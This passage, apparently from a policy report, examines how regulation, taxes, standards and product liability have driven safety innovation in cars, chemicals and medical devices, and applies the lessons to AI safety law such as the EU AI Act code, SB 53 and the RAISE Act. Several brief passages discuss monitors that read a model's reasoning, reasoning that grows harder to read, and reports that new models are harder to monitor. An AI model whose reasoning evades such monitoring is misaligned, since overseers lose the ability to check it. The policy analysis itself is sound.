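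The incentive changes if the plant instead needs a permit for each ton it releases and can sell the permits it doesn't use. The better scrubber then frees 500 permits a year, worth $100,000 at $200 each.

In the 1990s, the US moved from a mandate to a system that let companies trade pollution permits. Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001) used data from individual power plants to examine what scrubber patents achieved under each. Under the mandate, new patents lowered the cost of running scrubbers, but there was little evidence that they helped scrubbers remove more pollution. Patents from the 1990s did improve removal.

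The number of scrubber patents peaked before trading began, but the later patents did more to clean the air. Counting patents alone would therefore make the mandate look better for innovation.

### Fuel prices and path dependence

Governments can also make pollution more expensive without requiring any particular result. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied how fuel prices, which vary mainly because of taxes, affected research by carmakers and suppliers in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency and Directed Technical Change* (2012). They compared about 6,500 "clean" patents, on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, with about 18,500 "dirty" ones on combustion engines. To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in Europe, Japan and the US.

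Fuel prices change for everyone in a country at once, but companies differ in where they sell. A company that sells mostly where fuel taxes rise has more reason to develop electric cars than one that sells mostly elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues used these differences to separate the effect of fuel prices from worldwide trends, and found that higher prices led companies to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. According to a later study, a 10% higher fuel price led to about 10% more clean patents and 5% fewer dirty ones.

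They also found path dependence, meaning that companies with more clean patents in the past went on to produce more of them, and the same was true of dirty patents. One reason, in their model, is that a company that already makes good gasoline cars sells many of them, so a further improvement pays off on every car it sells. The same improvement to an electric car that hardly anyone buys earns very little. Inventors also learned from others nearby, so a region with many engine specialists tended to produce more engine patents.

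Path dependence also means temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. Once a company knows enough about electric cars, further research on them may be profitable even without the rule that first prompted it.

### Standards compared with taxes

Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, compared fuel taxes with limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. They studied 3,646 patent holders from 2000 to 2016 and measured how fast the average carmaker had to improve:

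strictness = (current average emissions − target) / years left

In 2009, for example, new cars in the European Union emitted an average of 145.7 grams per kilometer, and the EU set a mandatory target of 130 grams for 2015. Carmakers had to cut 15.7 grams in six years, or about 2.6 grams a year. Voluntary targets and targets that the average car already met counted as zero.

The table shows the estimated change in patents after a 10% increase in each policy. For standards, the 10% increase is in one plus the strictness figure, so that the calculation can include zeros.

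| Type of patent | Standard 10% stricter | Fuel tax 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| All clean technologies | +1.9% | +2.8% |
| Electric cars | +3.0% | No clear effect |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | +2.2% | No clear effect |
| Hybrid cars | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Combustion engines | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A 10% change means something different for each policy, so taxes may not be more effective even though the first row seems to favor them. Rozendaal and Vollebergh give a more practical comparison. If every country they studied had adopted in 2017 the EU's present target of zero emissions from new cars by 2035, clean patenting would have risen by about 20%. Fuel taxes would have had to rise by roughly two-thirds for the same increase. The estimates for standards also held up better than those for taxes when the researchers changed their methods.

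Standards were responsible for an estimated 2,041 of the 16,146 clean patents from 2001 to 2016, or about one in eight. That is a substantial effect, but most of the patents would have existed without the standards.

Aghion and colleagues found no effect from emission standards. Rozendaal and Vollebergh point out that the study measured limits on ordinary air pollutants but counted patents for technology that reduces carbon dioxide. A carmaker can meet those limits more cheaply with a catalytic converter than with an electric car, so the result doesn't show that standards fail.

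In the newer study, stricter standards led to more research on electric cars but did not reduce research on combustion engines, which were still profitable. Carmakers could have met every standard of the period with combustion engines alone, so the standards were not technology-forcing in the strict sense. Companies may have increased their electric car research anyway because they expected tighter limits later.

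### DuPont's research when the pressure lifted

The case of the chemical company DuPont shows more directly what happens when a threat of regulation recedes. DuPont was a leading maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two scientists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. US agencies soon began to phase out CFCs in spray cans, their largest use at the time.

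In a September 1986 position statement, DuPont wrote that it had begun looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. Several compounds looked safe and suitable for some uses. One of them was already in large-scale production and could have replaced a more harmful CFC in refrigeration and air-conditioning if someone had developed the equipment. But DuPont wrote that neither the market nor regulation had "provided the needed incentives" to go further.

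The statement doesn't give a date for when the work stopped. A critical case study, *Du Pont*, reports that the company suspended it once Ronald Reagan, who opposed new regulation, took office in January 1981. That date fits DuPont's account. By September 1986 the company had reviewed and updated its earlier work and supported a worldwide limit on emissions. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, a year later, in September 1987, so DuPont returned to the subject when it expected a treaty but before one existed.

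In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) says this followed nearly two decades of wavering, but the scientists' warning had come only 14 years earlier.

The evidence of danger changed along with regulation. In the early 1980s, CFC production was below its 1974 peak, and computer models predicted little ozone loss for decades. Then in 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. So a company that cared only about the danger might also have slowed its research and then sped it up. But DuPont itself blamed the missing incentives, though it had an interest in explaining why it had no substitutes ready.

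The pause delayed substitutes. DuPont estimated in 1986 that they would take about five years to bring to market, because it had to test whether they were toxic, build factories and wait for customers to change their equipment. In March 1988 the company still said substitutes for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. If DuPont had not paused its work in 1980, some might have been ready around the time scientists discovered the ozone damage over Antarctica.

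DuPont also argued that only joint action by many countries would work, partly because of the effects on trade. Frontier AI companies now say much the same about slowing down. DuPont was sincere enough to support a treaty when governments offered one. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how leading chemical companies first opposed binding rules and later helped make the treaty a success.

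### California's zero-emission mandate

In 1990 California required that a certain share of the cars each carmaker sold have no exhaust emissions, which in practice meant electric cars. The rule required companies to develop a different kind of car, and they did not meet it. Rozendaal and Vollebergh report that California loosened its targets several times in the late 1990s and 2000s by lowering the required share and letting companies meet part of it with hybrids and natural gas cars.

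Unlike the Clean Air Act, California's mandate depended on what customers chose to buy. Every new car in 1975 had to meet the Act's limits, so nobody could buy a dirtier new one. Under the California mandate, carmakers had to persuade some people to choose an electric car when they could still buy a gasoline one. GM had faced the same difficulty when it offered airbags as an option.

The weaker rules still had some effect. Rozendaal and Vollebergh credit California's rules and Japan's fuel economy program with encouraging research on hybrids in the early 2000s. This is their reading of the history, since their statistics show no clear effect of standards on hybrid patents. They attribute the later growth in electric car research to the stricter American and European standards announced from around 2009. The number of electric cars in the world grew from about 17,000 in 2010 to more than 40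 million by 2023.

California's original goal was therefore achievable, but decades later than planned. A regulator that loosens a target may keep some useful research going, but it also teaches companies that they may not be penalized for missing the next one.

### What made the rules work, and whether AI safety is similar

| Case | Target | Deadline | Technology at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
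| Car exhaust | Grams per mile | Delayed, but with binding interim limits | Catalysts known, but not ready for cars | Converters from 1975 |
| Airbags | Injuries to a crash-test dummy | The agency could move it | Early airbags | Common only about 15 years later |
| CFCs | Amount produced | None for most uses until the 1987 treaty | Possible substitutes known by 1980 | Research stopped, then resumed |
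| Zero-emission cars | Share of sales | Loosened several times | Electric cars too expensive for most buyers | Hybrids first, electric cars much later |

All four cases had a measurable target, so having one was not enough for success. The cases differ more in how credible the deadline was and how close the technology was to working. Competing suppliers probably helped too, by developing solutions and contradicting claims that a target was impossible. But GM had an outside supplier for its airbag sensors, so having a supplier didn't guarantee success. Four cases can only suggest which conditions help such rules succeed.

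Only some AI safety problems have **measurable targets**. A regulator could require a filter to block a certain share of requests for help with biological weapons, or require a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch a certain share of misbehavior. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model will cause a catastrophe. A bad target could also misdirect research. The safetywashing study found that a company could raise its score on some popular safety tests just by making its model more capable. Even a physical measurement can fail if companies cheat, as Volkswagen did with software that recognized emissions tests.

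A **credible deadline** is harder to set for AI than it was for cars. The Clean Air Act took 11 years to reach its final limits, while frontier companies release new models every few months, so a rule written for today's models could be obsolete before it takes effect. Companies may also doubt that a government would ban its country's best models while foreign rivals keep selling theirs. Congress and EPA had a similar problem with carmakers, and interim limits helped by giving EPA an option between closing factories and demanding nothing. AI rules could also tighten in stages, for example by requiring better monitoring at each stage.

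Whether the technology is feasible depends on what the rule demands. Filters and monitors already exist, and companies can improve them without replacing their models. In this respect they resemble the catalytic converter. Readable reasoning is also feasible, since earlier models had it, but keeping it may reduce performance. Models built to be interpretable are more like the electric car of 1990, because they still cost far too much to train. Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose assistant is safe, so a rule demanding such a proof within five years would probably lead to delays or exemptions unless the government was willing to keep these assistants off the market.

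**Rival suppliers** are the condition that AI safety meets least well. Engelhard could test a catalyst on any car it bought. An outside company can build a filter for a frontier model's answers, but it usually can't change the model's training or study its internal workings, because the developer keeps these secret. Researchers can experiment on models that anyone can download, but the results may not carry over to the most capable ones. Government institutes and non-profits such as METR can examine some frontier models, but they depend on the companies for access and don't earn more when rules are strict. A regulator that wants to know whether a deeper safeguard is possible therefore often has to ask the companies that would pay for it.

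## AI regulation and its effect on research so far

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require companies to assess risks and disclose what they find. Unlike the Clean Air Act, they do not set safety targets that existing technology cannot meet. They also do not require companies to spend a particular amount on research. They can still affect research indirectly, because a company that must test for a danger may need better tests, and a bad result may force it to develop a safeguard.

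| | EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2, 2025, enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | Due on January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers of the most capable models, at first those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Largely the same companies as in California |
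| Main duties | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, prevent theft of models, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
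| Does it require research? | Not directly, but companies may need research to meet the duties | No | No |

California's law makes one kind of voluntary promise enforceable, because a company can be fined for breaking the safety framework it has published. But the company writes the framework itself and can loosen it later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

The EU's rules go further. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply, and those that don't sign it have to show compliance in another way. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers four dangers in particular: biological and similar weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.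 The experts who drafted it assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

### From a legal duty to a research project

Under the code, a company must test its models for these dangers with methods at least as good as the state of the art. The tests must include an open-ended search for unexpected behavior. The company must give its testers enough staff, computing power and engineering support, and the code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests. The company must usually also hire independent testers and give them adequate access to the model. This requirement creates some demand for outside suppliers, and AI safety otherwise lacks such demand.

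The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead. Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the company's own standard is to block 99% of requests for such help. If its best filter blocks only 90%, the company has to improve the filter, find another safeguard or keep the model off the market. This gives a research team a specific problem to solve before the model can be released.

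Good evidence supports this last step. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's improved classifiers are one example, but Anthropic built them to meet its own policy and deployed them about ten weeks before the EU's duties began.

There is much less evidence that the law caused the testing. Companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities, and 12 published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary. Some may have been preparing for the EU's rules, which lawmakers adopted in 2024. If so, comparing research from before and after August 2025 would understate the law's effect.

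The code also gives companies a lot of freedom. Each company defines its own risk levels and explains which ones are acceptable. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company that sets a lenient standard will need fewer new safeguards unless regulators challenge its reasoning.

The requirement to use state-of-the-art tests could make the rules stricter over time. If one company publishes a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, its rivals may have to match it. That gives a company with a strong testing team a reason to publish, since doing so raises its rivals' costs. But if nobody develops a better test, companies can keep using the old one, so the requirement is more reliable at spreading better tests than at getting companies to develop them.

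The code mentions research only in its introductory principles, which say the code should encourage companies to advance the state of the art in safety. Its list of possible safeguards includes mathematical guarantees and methods for making a model's written reasoning more transparent. A company could therefore comply by taking an alternative development path, but it could also use filters and train its model to refuse harmful requests, and both are much easier to add to an existing product.

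OpenAI's Astra model shows how disclosure rules can affect research without changing the product. The code lists reasoning that has become harder for humans to read as an example of what companies should report to regulators. This duty may have encouraged OpenAI's research on the problem, although the company also needs readable reasoning for its own safety checks. But the code doesn't prohibit less readable reasoning, so OpenAI could release the model if it judged the overall risk acceptable.

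### Money for safety teams

The code's closest requirement to a research budget is that companies give the people who manage these risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but it doesn't specify how much is appropriate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this group of duties but focuses on who should be responsible for what, because companies most need clarification on that.

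An earlier version, the European Commission's December 2024 *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, suggested that large companies spend 10% of all their research hours on exploratory safety research, meaning open-ended work to discover unknown dangers. It also suggested that, for the most serious risks, the engineering hours spent testing for everything a model can do should be 75% of those spent on the company's largest project outside safety.

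Both figures were only potential targets, and neither is in the final code. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought big companies could mostly manage the draft's most demanding requirements (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argued that fixed percentages of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating their tests.

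That objection has become stronger as AI does more of the research. If a company has 100 people testing models by hand full time, and then builds AI agents that let 20 people do twice as much testing, staff hours fall by 80% even though the testing has doubled. A company could also meet a target for staff hours while giving its safety researchers hardly any computing power. A target for computing power would avoid both problems, but regulators would need a way to check what each computing job was for.

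### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission can now inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The size of the fine matters because of the incentives described earlier. Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual turnover is considering skipping a $20 million testing program, and expects a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine if it does. Under EU law the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, so the expected cost of skipping the tests is $60 million, and the company should pay for them. Under California's maximum of $1 million for one violation, the expected cost is only $50,000.

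The company may expect a much smaller chance of punishment if regulators have few people to check its claims. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100. If the chance of a fine were 1% instead of 5%, the expected cost of skipping the tests would fall to $12 million, which is less than the tests cost.

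The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes questions about how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. If the Commission publishes the answers, they could be the first direct evidence of what companies changed under EU law.

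An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarizes, argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to verify companies' claims, including those about their use of computing power. Such checks would also help regulators see whether safety teams receive the resources the code requires.

The EU has kept to its timetable for general-purpose models. But it has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies may conclude that they can win delays, as carmakers did in the 1970s.

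It is too early to measure the effect of any of these laws on safety research. A project that began after August 2026 may not produce a paper until 2027, and the share of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences was already rising years before the rules applied. There is also no good comparison group. Meta didn't sign the code, but it still has to obey the AI Act. Because not signing was Meta's choice, any difference between its research and other companies' may have existed beforehand.

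### A forced withdrawal in the United States

The legal publication Lawfare reported in October that the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Losing sales of its best models every day gives a company a strong reason to fix whatever the government objects to.

But 19 days is too short for most research. In that time a company can adjust a filter, run more tests or restrict who may use a model, mainly with methods it already has. The longer-term effect depends on whether companies expect more such orders and know how to avoid them. If they know which safeguards will satisfy the government, they can develop them before the next release. If they don't, they may put more effort into lobbying officials than into research.

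### An experiment with managers

Researchers have tested how managers react to the prospect of AI regulation. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, retail and transport, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. A control group read a text about AI that mentioned concerns such as safety and bias but no regulation. Four other groups instead read about one of the following:

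- a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies disclose how their AI systems affect safety, fairness and privacy
- the approach of the federal agency that regulates their industry
- existing law, such as the duty to avoid harming people through negligence
- California's consumer privacy law

All the managers then divided an imaginary AI budget among six uses and described their plans for AI. The researchers assigned the texts at random, so differences between the groups' average answers should come from the texts or from chance.

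Managers who read about the general law planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes. They also gave AI strategy, which received about 15% of the budget on average, an extra 3 percentage points. Across the groups that read about regulation, managers took the extra money for strategy mainly from the budgets for training employees and buying AI products. All four texts made managers consider safety more important, but none had a clear overall effect on plans for joint research, patents or new products.

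The results varied by industry. In health care, managers who read about regulation were more likely to plan AI patents, while reading about the general law made retail managers less likely to do so. These differences call for some caution because three industries, four texts and three measures of innovation make 36 comparisons, and about two would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The strongest health care results met a stricter 1% standard, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

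The text about privacy law led managers at firms with less than $10 million in revenue to plan to spend a larger share of their AI budget on research and development, while managers at larger firms planned to spend a smaller share. The researchers suggest that new privacy rules cost large firms more because they rely more on data they already hold. This would fit a shift toward AI methods that need less personal data, but the survey didn't ask what kind of research the managers had in mind.

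The experiment is weak evidence about frontier AI companies. The managers took about seven minutes to answer and were spending imaginary money. Most of them worked for businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and shops, whose easiest response to a new rule is to use less AI, which a company that sells AI can't do. The survey's research category also covered any new AI product or process, so spending a larger share on it would not necessarily mean more safety research.

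In Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers acknowledge that their findings concern intentions, not behavior. They add that regulation might slow innovation among businesses that use AI while encouraging companies that make it to invest in neglected fields. The version that Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues published in a law and economics journal, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024), focuses on ethical concerns and plans to use AI, where the results were clearest.

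### Requiring or subsidizing safety research

Some proposals would change research budgets directly, such as the abandoned EU target of 10% of research hours. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) recommends a tax credit, partly because American politicians are more likely to accept rewards than new restrictions. Arbel argues that rich AI companies don't need the money, but that a credit could change how a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

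A credit could work better than a grant, because in the heater model a company responds to outside money by cutting its own spending. If the government instead refunds 25% of whatever the company spends, each extra dollar of research costs it only 75 cents. The company then spends until

8a × e^(−s/50) = 0.75

which gives s = 50 ln(8a/0.75). For a company that bears a quarter of the harm (a = 0.25), that is about $49 million, up from $35 million without the credit. The credit costs the government about $12 million, raises research by about $14 million and reduces the remaining fire damage from $200 million to $150 million.

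This assumes that the government can recognize safety research. Suppose the company also spends $100 million on making its heaters warm a room faster, and persuades the tax office that a quicker heater is safer because people leave it on for less time. It receives another $25 million without changing anything it does. A required minimum share of safety research has the same problem. An AI company with 1,000 researchers, 40 of whom work on safety, could meet a 10% target by moving 60 people to safety research, or by relabeling 60 people who already train its chatbot to follow instructions, since that work has some connection to safety.

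Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to distinguish from work on capabilities, and proposes audits. Arbel also argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies to that work. But a company needs no elaborate scheme to relabel capabilities research as safety research, and if it was going to do the research anyway, any credit it can claim is extra money.

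The main precedent for Arbel's proposal is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs later won approval. The law generally defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, which a tax office can check more easily than whether an AI project was really about safety.

A government could reduce relabeling by paying only for specific kinds of work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as removing a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens, but it would have to choose the right topics and keep the list up to date. It could instead reward results. Arbel proposes a tax credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, and priority in government contracts for companies that lead on safety. A company would then have to pass the certificate's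 tests, however it labeled its research. This works only if the tests measure safety rather than general ability.

Purchasing rules also depend on what the government wants from AI. The Pentagon's ban on Claude, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use, showed that a large customer can punish a company for being cautious. Officials could use the same buying power to reward safety research, but a company might hesitate to begin a five-year project for a customer whose requirements could change after the next election.

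## What product liability did to research on medical devices

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or supplier to pay for harm from a defective product. Unlike a tax credit for safety research, it doesn't depend on officials being able to tell which research is about safety. Courts make the company pay once its product has injured people, and the company has to work out how to prevent further injuries.

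Economists have studied product liability's effect on research most closely in medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial hips. US device makers face many large lawsuits and must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling most of their riskier products, so there are detailed records of both the lawsuits and the applications. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Later studies mostly contradict this, although one found a large fall in innovation.

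### How lawsuits change the value of a safer design

A lawsuit makes the old product less profitable, because every further sale may add another claim. It also warns customers, who may then pay more for something safer. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combine these effects in a simple model of a company deciding whether to replace its product. In slightly adapted notation, lawsuits make a replacement more likely if

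m × (Δ + ρL) > R

Here m is the number of customers, and Δ is how much less each will pay for the old product after hearing about the danger. ρ is the probability that a customer with the old product joins the lawsuit, and L is what each claim costs the company. R is the extra research needed to make the new product safer.

Suppose a heater company has 100,000 customers. Each would now pay $30 less for the usual heater, and 1% of them would bring a claim costing $5,000. The lawsuits make replacing the heater worth an extra $8 million (100,000 × ($30 + 1% × $5,000)). They speed up the replacement if a safer design needs $5 million of extra research, but delay it if the design needs $12 million, because the company can no longer launch an ordinary new model without that research.

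Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, advise managers that some safety features mainly attract buyers while others mainly protect against lawsuits. Customers might pay extra for a tip-over switch, for example, but not for better wiring they never see, even if it prevents more fires.

If customers know about a danger, a company may make its product safer to avoid losing sales, even without lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that market forces often have this effect, and that the case for product liability is therefore weak for a wide range of products. Their argument is less convincing when customers can't judge the danger, or when the product injures people who never bought it.

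Lawsuits can also hold back research in ways the formula leaves out. They use up money and staff time, and a company may not know until the case ends what safety standard the court will expect. Officials may even consider banning the whole type of product, as they did with silicone breast implants in 1992.

Courts may also treat unfamiliar designs more harshly. Galasso and Luo cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If courts behave this way, liability could discourage a company from trying a different development path, even a safer one.

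### Redesign as evidence

If a company redesigns its product to be safer during a lawsuit, its opponents can argue that the old design was defective. US states differ on whether injured people can use a redesign as evidence. Even where they can't, their lawyers may find other ways to use it, so legal advisers tell companies to think carefully before changing anything.

Suppose the heater company faces 10,000 claims of $50,000 each, or $500 million in total, and the case will last seven years. A safer heater would earn it an extra $5 million a year, or $35 million by the end of the case. If launching the safer heater raises the chance of losing by 10 percentage points, it adds $50 million to the expected damages. The company does better by selling the more dangerous heater until the case ends, unless seven more years of fires would add over $15 million in new claims.

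### Research spending as liability costs rise

The earliest large study, Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), looked at how much companies paid for liability in general, whether or not they were in court. It used data on the insurance costs and research spending of large American manufacturers from 1984 to 1987. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 4% to 4.6%.

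Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, but very high costs were associated with less. The heater model described earlier can't produce this reversal because it assumes the company will keep selling heaters whatever happens. In reality, a company can drop a product if the expected damages exceed what the product earns, and then it has no reason to make that product safer.

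Viscusi describes how G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending its Copper-7 contraceptive device against four lawsuits. The device's annual sales were only $11 million, so Searle stopped selling it.

Viscusi and Moore also found that product liability was more strongly linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. This makes sense because courts were paying more attention to faulty designs, which better manufacturing can't fix. But the study compared different companies over a few years, so part of the link may have another cause. Drug companies, for example, might do a lot of research and face many lawsuits simply because of the business they are in.

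### Limits on malpractice damages

Liability can also affect a company's research by changing what its customers want. A doctor who worries about malpractice lawsuits may choose a device partly to reduce the risk of being sued. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that companies and other inventors patented fewer medical devices in states that limited doctors' liability.

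In the model, a doctor values a device by its benefit to the patient, minus the probability of a malpractice dispute times its cost. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical devices.

| | Older device | New, safer device |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per patient | $1,000 | $900 |
| Probability of a dispute | 2% | 0.5% |
| Value to the doctor if a dispute costs $10,000 | $800 | $850 |
| Value to the doctor if a new law cuts the cost to $5,000 | $900 | $875 |

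The doctor switches back to the older device after the law passes, so developing the safer one is no longer profitable. The same law would increase demand for a device that was riskier but worked much better. The law could therefore increase or decrease research overall, although a decrease is more likely in fields where existing treatments are risky.

Galasso and Luo tested how liability affects device research using patents from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states changed their limits on damages for pain and suffering. States had about 14% fewer device patents when a limit was in force, or about 24 a year instead of 28 in a typical state. Most of the decrease came after a limit had been in force for five years, which is plausible given how long research takes.

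The decrease was largest in fields where malpractice claims are common, such as surgery and orthopedics, while dentistry and optics showed no clear change. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general slump in those states is unlikely to explain the decrease.

The limits had no clear effect on the most or least valuable patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The drop was mostly in patents of middling value, which suggests that fear of malpractice lawsuits had encouraged useful improvements more than breakthroughs. However, Galasso and Luo counted all device patents, so the 14% drop includes inventions that had little to do with safety.

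### Implant makers lose their suppliers

DuPont had resumed its research on CFC substitutes when it expected a treaty, but it responded to lawsuits over medical implants by leaving the market. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines how this affected the companies that depended on suppliers like DuPont.

In the 1980s a company called Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked its implants at first, but then noticed that some were breaking into fragments and damaging bone. Facing many lawsuits, Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic for the implants and could afford to pay.

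DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's plastic, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from selling it. Suppliers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and several other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Suppliers earned only about 0.005% as much from the implant market as from selling the same kinds of material to other industries.

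Galasso and Luo use a model to show why suppliers might leave the implant market instead of raising their prices. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of plastic is spread evenly from $0 to $10, and the plastic costs almost nothing to produce. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging $5, and half of the implant makers buy. If each sale carries an expected $4 in legal costs, the best price is $7 and only 30% buy. Once the expected legal costs reach $10, no implant maker would pay enough to cover them, so the supplier leaves. Its research hardly changes, because most of its customers are in other industries.

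Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started. Patents in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. After 1990, implant patents were 36% lower than they would have been if the earlier gap had stayed the same, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. FDA applications for the riskiest class of implants fell by about 50%. Patents on the plastics themselves did not fall, even at DuPont.

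The number of implant operations did not fall relative to other procedures, which suggests that fear among patients did not cause the decline in patents. Patents by foreign inventors, who could more easily buy from suppliers outside the US, also fell less than those by Americans.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of raw materials from most of these lawsuits, as long as they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents recovered within about five years but did not rise above their earlier path to make up for the missing years, which suggests that many inventions were lost rather than delayed. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss cost patients, hospitals and companies at least $4.1 billion a year, though this doesn't fully subtract the harm that some of the missing implants would have done.

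Tsoy's model of AI companies predicts that moving liability from one company to another has no effect, because the two will renegotiate their prices. That prediction fails when the companies can't shift the cost between them, as happened with DuPont and Vitek. DuPont's defense cost about $25,000 for each person who sued, which no realistic change in the price of five cents' worth of plastic could have covered, and Vitek was bankrupt and couldn't pay DuPont back.

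### Device makers in court

Galasso and Luo also studied lawsuits against the device makers themselves. They followed 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020 and found that 16 of them faced a total of 37 mass lawsuits, which combined 215,483 individual cases. For each year, they recorded whether each company applied to the FDA to sell a new product in each of 2,089 product categories.

In categories that led to a lawsuit at any point, a company applied in 37% of the years when it was not in court. During a lawsuit, the probability that it applied fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40%. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. The decline didn't depend on whether the company eventually lost. The decline was smaller, about 10 points, when the researchers compared products only with the most similar ones from the same company.

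Other companies selling the same type of device also held back, but by only about 6 points. The companies being sued did not launch fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones. They launched slightly more in distant categories within the same medical specialty, perhaps because they moved staff and money there.

The timing supports the idea that companies delay a redesign for legal reasons. Applications fell soon after a lawsuit began, stayed low until it ended, however long that took, and returned to normal around the second year afterward. If companies had only needed time to develop something safer, applications should have started to recover during the longer lawsuits. People in the industry also told the researchers that companies worry that a redesign will count against them.

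Research continued during lawsuits. Patenting did not fall and may have risen, and more of it was about safety. The table compares the safety measures with their levels in the years before a lawsuit.

| Measure | During the lawsuit | After the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company's patents in the field that are about safety | Up 1.7 percentage points | Back to normal |
| Share of problem reports about newly launched devices that involve injury or death | Down 21 points | Down 47 points |

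An increase of 1.7 points is large, since only 6.6% of the companies' device patents were about safety. The researchers identified these patents by words such as "safe", "failure" and "error" in the title or abstract, so the count is approximate. The change in the companies' research agenda ended when the lawsuit did, but later devices may still have used the inventions that came from it.

The evidence that devices became safer is incomplete because nobody recorded how many patients used each one. The number of serious reports fell, but that could be because fewer devices were sold. Lower sales wouldn't explain why the share of reports that were serious also fell. However, doctors might have stopped using these devices on their sickest patients, which would make the devices look safer than they were.

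### Two natural experiments

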